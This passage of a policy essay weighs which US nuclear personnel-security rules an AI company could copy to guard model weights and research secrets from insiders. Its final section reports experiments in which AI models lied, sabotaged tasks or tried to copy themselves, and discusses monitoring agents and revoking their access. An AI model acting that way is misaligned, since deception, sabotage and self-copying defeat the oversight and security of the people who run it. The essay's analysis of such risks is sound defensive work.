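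The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. That is equivalent to about $45 million to $52 million a year, almost all of it for the industry. The package also covers armed guards, spent fuel and classified information, so these totals don't show what less drug testing would save.

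The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, objected to the proposal on the day the NRC announced it. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, said the aim was "simply to save reactor owners money". UCS objected that security forces would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It also objected that plants could replace their own armed responders with local police, who it feared could be slow and poorly prepared. That concern would still apply even though a plant would need the NRC's approval before relying entirely on outside responders. The NRC's announcement (2026) quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the proposal removes needless burdens "without compromising security".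 UCS's statement does not mention drug testing or access authorization, so it is not evidence that critics oppose those changes.

Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) reported that the rule was still a proposal in mid-July 2026, with public comments open until July 27. Its later status is less clear. Anyone copying the 50 percent rate or the other current requirements should first check whether a final rule has replaced them.

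### Lighter rules for advanced reactors

A separate rule for advanced reactors, which the NRC finalized in March 2026, already lets eligible plants skip psychological assessments and the full training in behavioral observation (10 CFR 73.120). They can instead give staff brief guidance on reporting, similar to the "If you see something, say something" campaign. The NRC reasoned that a person could do less damage at these plants.

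The same rule added Subpart M to Part 26. Advanced-reactor licensees can choose Subpart M in place of most of the ordinary fitness-for-duty program. It calls for refresher training every two years. In small groups, workers can tell from the pattern of random tests who is likely to be next, so a plant with too few staff for unpredictable testing must join a pool shared by several employers, from which an outside administrator picks people to test. Subpart M also covers some people who never enter the plant, including those who direct its safety or security from elsewhere.

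The NRC proposed still more flexibility for very small reactors in May 2026. Pillsbury explains that these plants could screen workers with hair tests or with entrance sensors that detect drugs or alcohol. A positive result would generally lead to an ordinary for-cause test before any penalty. Operators of the lowest-risk designs could write their own fitness-for-duty programs if they showed the NRC that the programs would work and fit the danger their reactors posed.

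## Which nuclear measures could work at an AI company

Much of Part 26 exists because an impaired reactor operator can cause an accident without meaning any harm. Theft of model weights is usually deliberate, and AI companies also have to worry about staff who leak research ideas or secretly corrupt a model. A nuclear measure is worth copying only if it would make such acts harder to commit or easier to notice.

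No published proposal for AI companies appears to use 10 CFR 73.56 or Part 26 as its model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-tier vetting scheme modeled on government clearances and drafted with advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. So the case for each NRC measure depends on how well it fits an AI company.

### Deciding whom to cover

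An AI company could adopt the test for electronic access in the Code of Federal Regulations almost unchanged, because the test depends on what people can do, wherever they work. It would cover an engineer who can alter a training run from home, but not a salesperson who works near the servers.

The NRC's test concerns actions that could harm a plant's operation, so it would miss the copying of model weights, which leaves the original working. A company would also have to apply the test to everyone who can read or copy the weights, and to the administrators who could give themselves that access.

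Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies assign every job a sensitivity level and review it each year. Only people at the top level could enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs. This is close to unescorted access in the nuclear industry, with a two-person rule added.

### Short access lists

Limiting access helps whatever the insider's motive. An engineer who takes a bribe, gives in to threats against their family or falls for a phishing email can expose only what their accounts can reach. Short access lists are therefore probably the best nuclear measure to copy.

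The 31-day renewal is the most useful detail. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that employees tend to accumulate access because nobody cancels their old rights when they change roles. An AI company could make permissions expire automatically unless a manager renews them. Managers might still approve every renewal without looking, so the company should check how often they remove someone's access.

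AI companies already accept much of this in principle. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers, and its *Issue Brief* draws on members' publications and talks with their security experts. It recommends giving people only the access they need and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks. For insider threats, it also recommends keeping accurate access records, monitoring for unusual activity, labeling sensitive data and training staff. The list doesn't include background screening, but members may still do it. Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to its model weights required authorization from two people and that it restricted the flow of data out of the systems holding the weights. These are the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of what companies consider reasonable than of how well the controls work.

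### Secrets that people carry in their heads

Access lists protect a large file better than they protect an idea, because a researcher can give away a valuable training method in a short conversation without moving any data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's five security levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. The experts in the study consistently rated human intelligence operations as the most serious threat, and thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees.

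The study's main remedy is to divide knowledge into compartments. In one example, a researcher who chooses training data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. At level 2, the recipe's owners give her a summary instead of the recipe. At level 3, the company also logs and monitors the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve it, and her copy carries a unique marker so investigators could trace a leak. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe.

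Each level also adds measures aimed at staff:

| Level | Main personnel measures added for algorithmic insights |
|---|---|
| 2 | Security training, exit procedures, whistleblower reporting and protection |
| 3 | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual behavior |
| 4 | Approval for foreign travel, reporting of relationships, mandatory vacations, review of publications and social media posts |
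| 5 | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Levels 4 and 5 intrude much further into private life than the NRC's rules, which let a reactor worker vacation abroad without the plant's permission. The experts mostly agreed that strong security needs such intrusive measures and that they would be costly. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the cost, which probably depends on how long a given technique would stay secret anyway.

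### Screening under ordinary employment law

Suppose Ana Keller leaves her nuclear plant for a similar job at an AI company in San Francisco. Her new employer could check her identity, work history and references much as the plant did, but it would lack several of the plant's legal advantages.

The first thing an AI company would lack is access to FBI records. A nuclear plant can check Keller's fingerprints against them because Congress requires it to. No comparable law covers AI companies, so her new employer would normally have to buy a report from a commercial screening firm, which can miss a conviction in a place it doesn't search. Without such a law, the company also couldn't simply sign up for the FBI's automatic notices of later arrests.

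The company would also have to time its checks around the job offer. California's Fair Chance Act generally bars it from asking about convictions until it has made Keller a conditional offer. Before withdrawing the offer over a conviction, it must consider how the offense relates to the job and give her at least five business days to respond. The federal Americans with Disabilities Act also bars medical exams before an offer. If the company requires one afterward, it must require it of everyone entering the same kind of job. A psychological test designed to detect mental disorders counts as a medical exam. Once Keller starts work, any such exam must be job-related and consistent with business necessity, which would make the NRC's routine five-year reassessment harder to justify.

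None of this prevents serious screening. The company could make an offer, run the checks and withhold access to the weights until it had the results. California also restricts employers' use of credit reports, but it exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which should cover most people who work with model weights.

The psychological test seems to be the part of screening least worth copying. Martin and Mercer report that traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behavior, and that specialists still lack reliable predictors. When threats are rare, a weak predictor mostly flags innocent people. A company might still use a clinical interview for the few people who can copy whole models.

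A harder conflict is between disclosure law and the secrecy of counterintelligence assessments. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires a third party to investigate someone's character or background. The employer must describe the investigation, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. But Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

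The federal government could hold the sensitive information itself and give companies only a recommendation about access. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued in early June 2026, makes this more plausible. It directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include "assisting with personnel vetting." But because the memorandum is not a statute, it can't by itself give AI companies the legal right to FBI records that nuclear plants have. Keller would also find it hard to challenge a recommendation based on evidence she couldn't see. AI companies that copied only the vetting would leave out the safeguards that come with a denial at a plant.

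Private screening has limits even when the law allows it. Thiergart and colleagues propose a detailed disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances. For the top two tiers, they would also interview the candidate and references. They would repeat the screening every 13 to 18 months, far more often than nuclear plants do. But they leave open whether a private company could vet people well enough to stop the most capable states. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats good vetting as evidence of safety but warns that foreign agents are hard to catch.

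### Observation and dissent

According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turn against their organizations after joining. The known cases could exaggerate this pattern, because planted agents may be better at avoiding discovery. AI companies can often learn more about such a change from computer logs than from gossip. Linwei Ding uploaded files to a personal account for a year, and a colleague at the next desk might never have noticed.

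Colleagues can notice things that logs don't record, such as a sudden interest in someone else's project or a request to borrow a badge. But a duty to report "concerning behavior" could also lead to reports on people who only criticize the company. Many AI researchers say openly that they worry the technology is moving too fast. If those remarks went into a security file, people might stop raising safety problems, and losing those warnings could hurt the company more than catching a thief would help it.

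The nuclear industry combines appeals with legal protection for people who raise concerns. Under 10 CFR 50.7, a licensee may not fire or otherwise punish workers for reporting possible violations to their employer or the NRC. Workers can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Department of Labor, and the NRC can fine the licensee or revoke its license. The rule also forbids employment agreements that would stop someone from giving the NRC information.

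An AI company can copy the nuclear industry's appeal process, but not the regulator that backs it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, offers a partial substitute. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. This leaves out many engineers who might see a problem, though more general whistleblower laws may protect them.

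The company could reduce the danger further by asking staff to report conduct, not opinions. They would report a colleague who copied files to a personal account or asked someone to bypass a control, but not one who said the company should slow down. This rule would miss some warning signs, because recruiters do exploit political disagreement, as Cuba did with Ana Montes. But far more people disagree with their employer than spy on it, so reports of dissent alone would overwhelm investigators with false alarms. People outside the critic's chain of command should also decide any appeal, or a manager could use a security complaint to settle an argument.

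### Drug tests and working hours

Drug testing would add little protection against theft. Suppose again that 5 of a company's 5,000 staff are threats and that 250 people use illegal drugs. Assume, generously, that a user is five times as likely as a nonuser to be a threat. On average, only about one of the 250 users would be a threat, so even a perfect drug test would miss about four of the five threats and flag about 249 people who were not planning theft.

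Harsh penalties could even make extortion easier, because a foreign agent who learned of an employee's drug use could threaten to tell the company. The confidential help that Part 26 requires is more useful here than its tests. If employees can admit to addiction, debt or a family crisis without losing their jobs, an extortionist has little to threaten them with.

California law would also make the NRC's random testing hard to copy. The state's constitutional right to privacy applies to private employers, and courts have generally accepted random tests only for safety-sensitive jobs. A separate state law generally bars employers from penalizing people for using cannabis away from work. Nuclear plants can test for cannabis because federal rules require it.

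An intoxicated or exhausted engineer can delete important data or approve a fraudulent login. The company can guard against this without testing everyone. It can take people off sensitive work when they seem unfit, without punishing them, as nuclear plants do.

A cap on working hours would likewise mainly reduce mistakes. Mandatory vacations, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at level 4, would work better against deliberate misconduct. While an administrator is away, someone else does the job and may notice an unexplained account or a transfer that the administrator had been hiding. Banks have long used mandatory vacations against fraud, and an AI company could adopt them without a new law.

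### Shared records of denials

A shared register of denials, like the nuclear industry's, could help AI companies because researchers move between a small number of them. It would be much harder to run fairly than the nuclear register because AI companies have no common standard for access. One company might deny someone access for a serious lie, and another because a manager was unusually cautious.

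A register would probably also count as a consumer reporting agency under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would require it to keep accurate records and investigate disputes. It could also raise antitrust problems if competitors agreed not to hire people on the register. In 2010, the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and other technology companies over agreements not to recruit one another's staff. A security register would have a different purpose, but companies would still need legal advice, and perhaps a statute, before denying people jobs based on a competitor's decision.

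Companies could start by telling each other about attack methods without naming suspects. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should do first. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance. Personnel vetting was on the wider agenda but not among the ten most important areas. An employer can also ask applicants whether another AI company has ever withdrawn their access for security reasons, and seek their consent to confirm the answer.

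### Outside audit

NRC inspectors can check a nuclear plant's own audits, but no federal regulator inspects how AI companies screen their staff. An AI company could hire auditors to confirm, at least, that it checked references, canceled access when people changed jobs and gave rejected applicants a real appeal. The auditors could also stage an unauthorized request for model weights to see whether anyone approved it, which would test the controls more directly than reviewing the paperwork.

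The difficulty is making the auditor independent. Gekker and colleagues rank assessment and auditing protocols seventh in importance. Several of them disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security audits to AI developers. The recommendation may still be right, but it illustrates how a small pool of experts may end up setting the standard, selling the audit and advising the client. Thiergart and colleagues would let a company's own security chief certify its secure facilities, though they list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

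RAND has outlined several ways to organize compliance with AI security standards, including government enforcement for developers of high-risk models, a program that authorizes companies for federal work, and an industry group that certifies its members. Government enforcement comes closest to the NRC's role. An authorization program would give companies that want federal contracts a strong reason to join, but other companies could ignore it. An industry group could start sooner, though it might hesitate to deny certification to members whose dues fund it.

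### Foreign researchers and the June 2026 dispute

Stricter vetting could drive many of the best people away from American AI companies. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Some might leave, or never come, if they expected their employer to treat them as suspects.

A dispute in June 2026 showed how disruptive a rule based on nationality can be. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation. The order covered all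 foreign persons whatever their conduct, so it is not evidence about the risk from any employee.

Just Security argues for vetting individuals instead. Most foreign employees would only be checked for immigration status and against government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous abilities, would also answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with agents of certain countries. The few who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest review.

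The NRC's access rule supports this approach because it puts foreign workers through the same basic process as everyone else, apart from the immigration check. Employment law also supports it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and California law prohibit discrimination by national origin. Federal immigration law also bars employers from rejecting certain workers because of their citizenship, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

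Individual vetting would still burden some nationalities more than others. A researcher with parents in China will have more foreign contacts to explain than one whose family lives in Ohio, and may be easier for a foreign government to pressure, even if they are loyal. Export law will also exclude some people from certain work. For example, US policy is to deny Chinese nationals licenses for technical data about weapons, so a company might have to keep them out of tests designed to draw such information from a model. Excluding someone from those tests would do much less harm than excluding them from the company.

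### AI agents with staff-like access

AI agents can now hold much the same access as employees, and some personnel measures carry over to them better than others. Martin and Mercer compare a model's published documentation to a résumé and note that testers can question a model thousands of times without tiring it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, recommends that the US government test models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously and revoke their access if they misbehave. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which models lied, sabotaged tasks or tried to copy themselves, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does this in a test may not act the same way in use. Short access lists and continued observation therefore transfer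 well, while credit checks and drug tests have no obvious equivalent. A company should also repeat its tests whenever it updates a model, because the update may change how the model behaves. Agents that run on the same model may share the same flaw, so a second agent's approval would be a weaker safeguard than a second person's.
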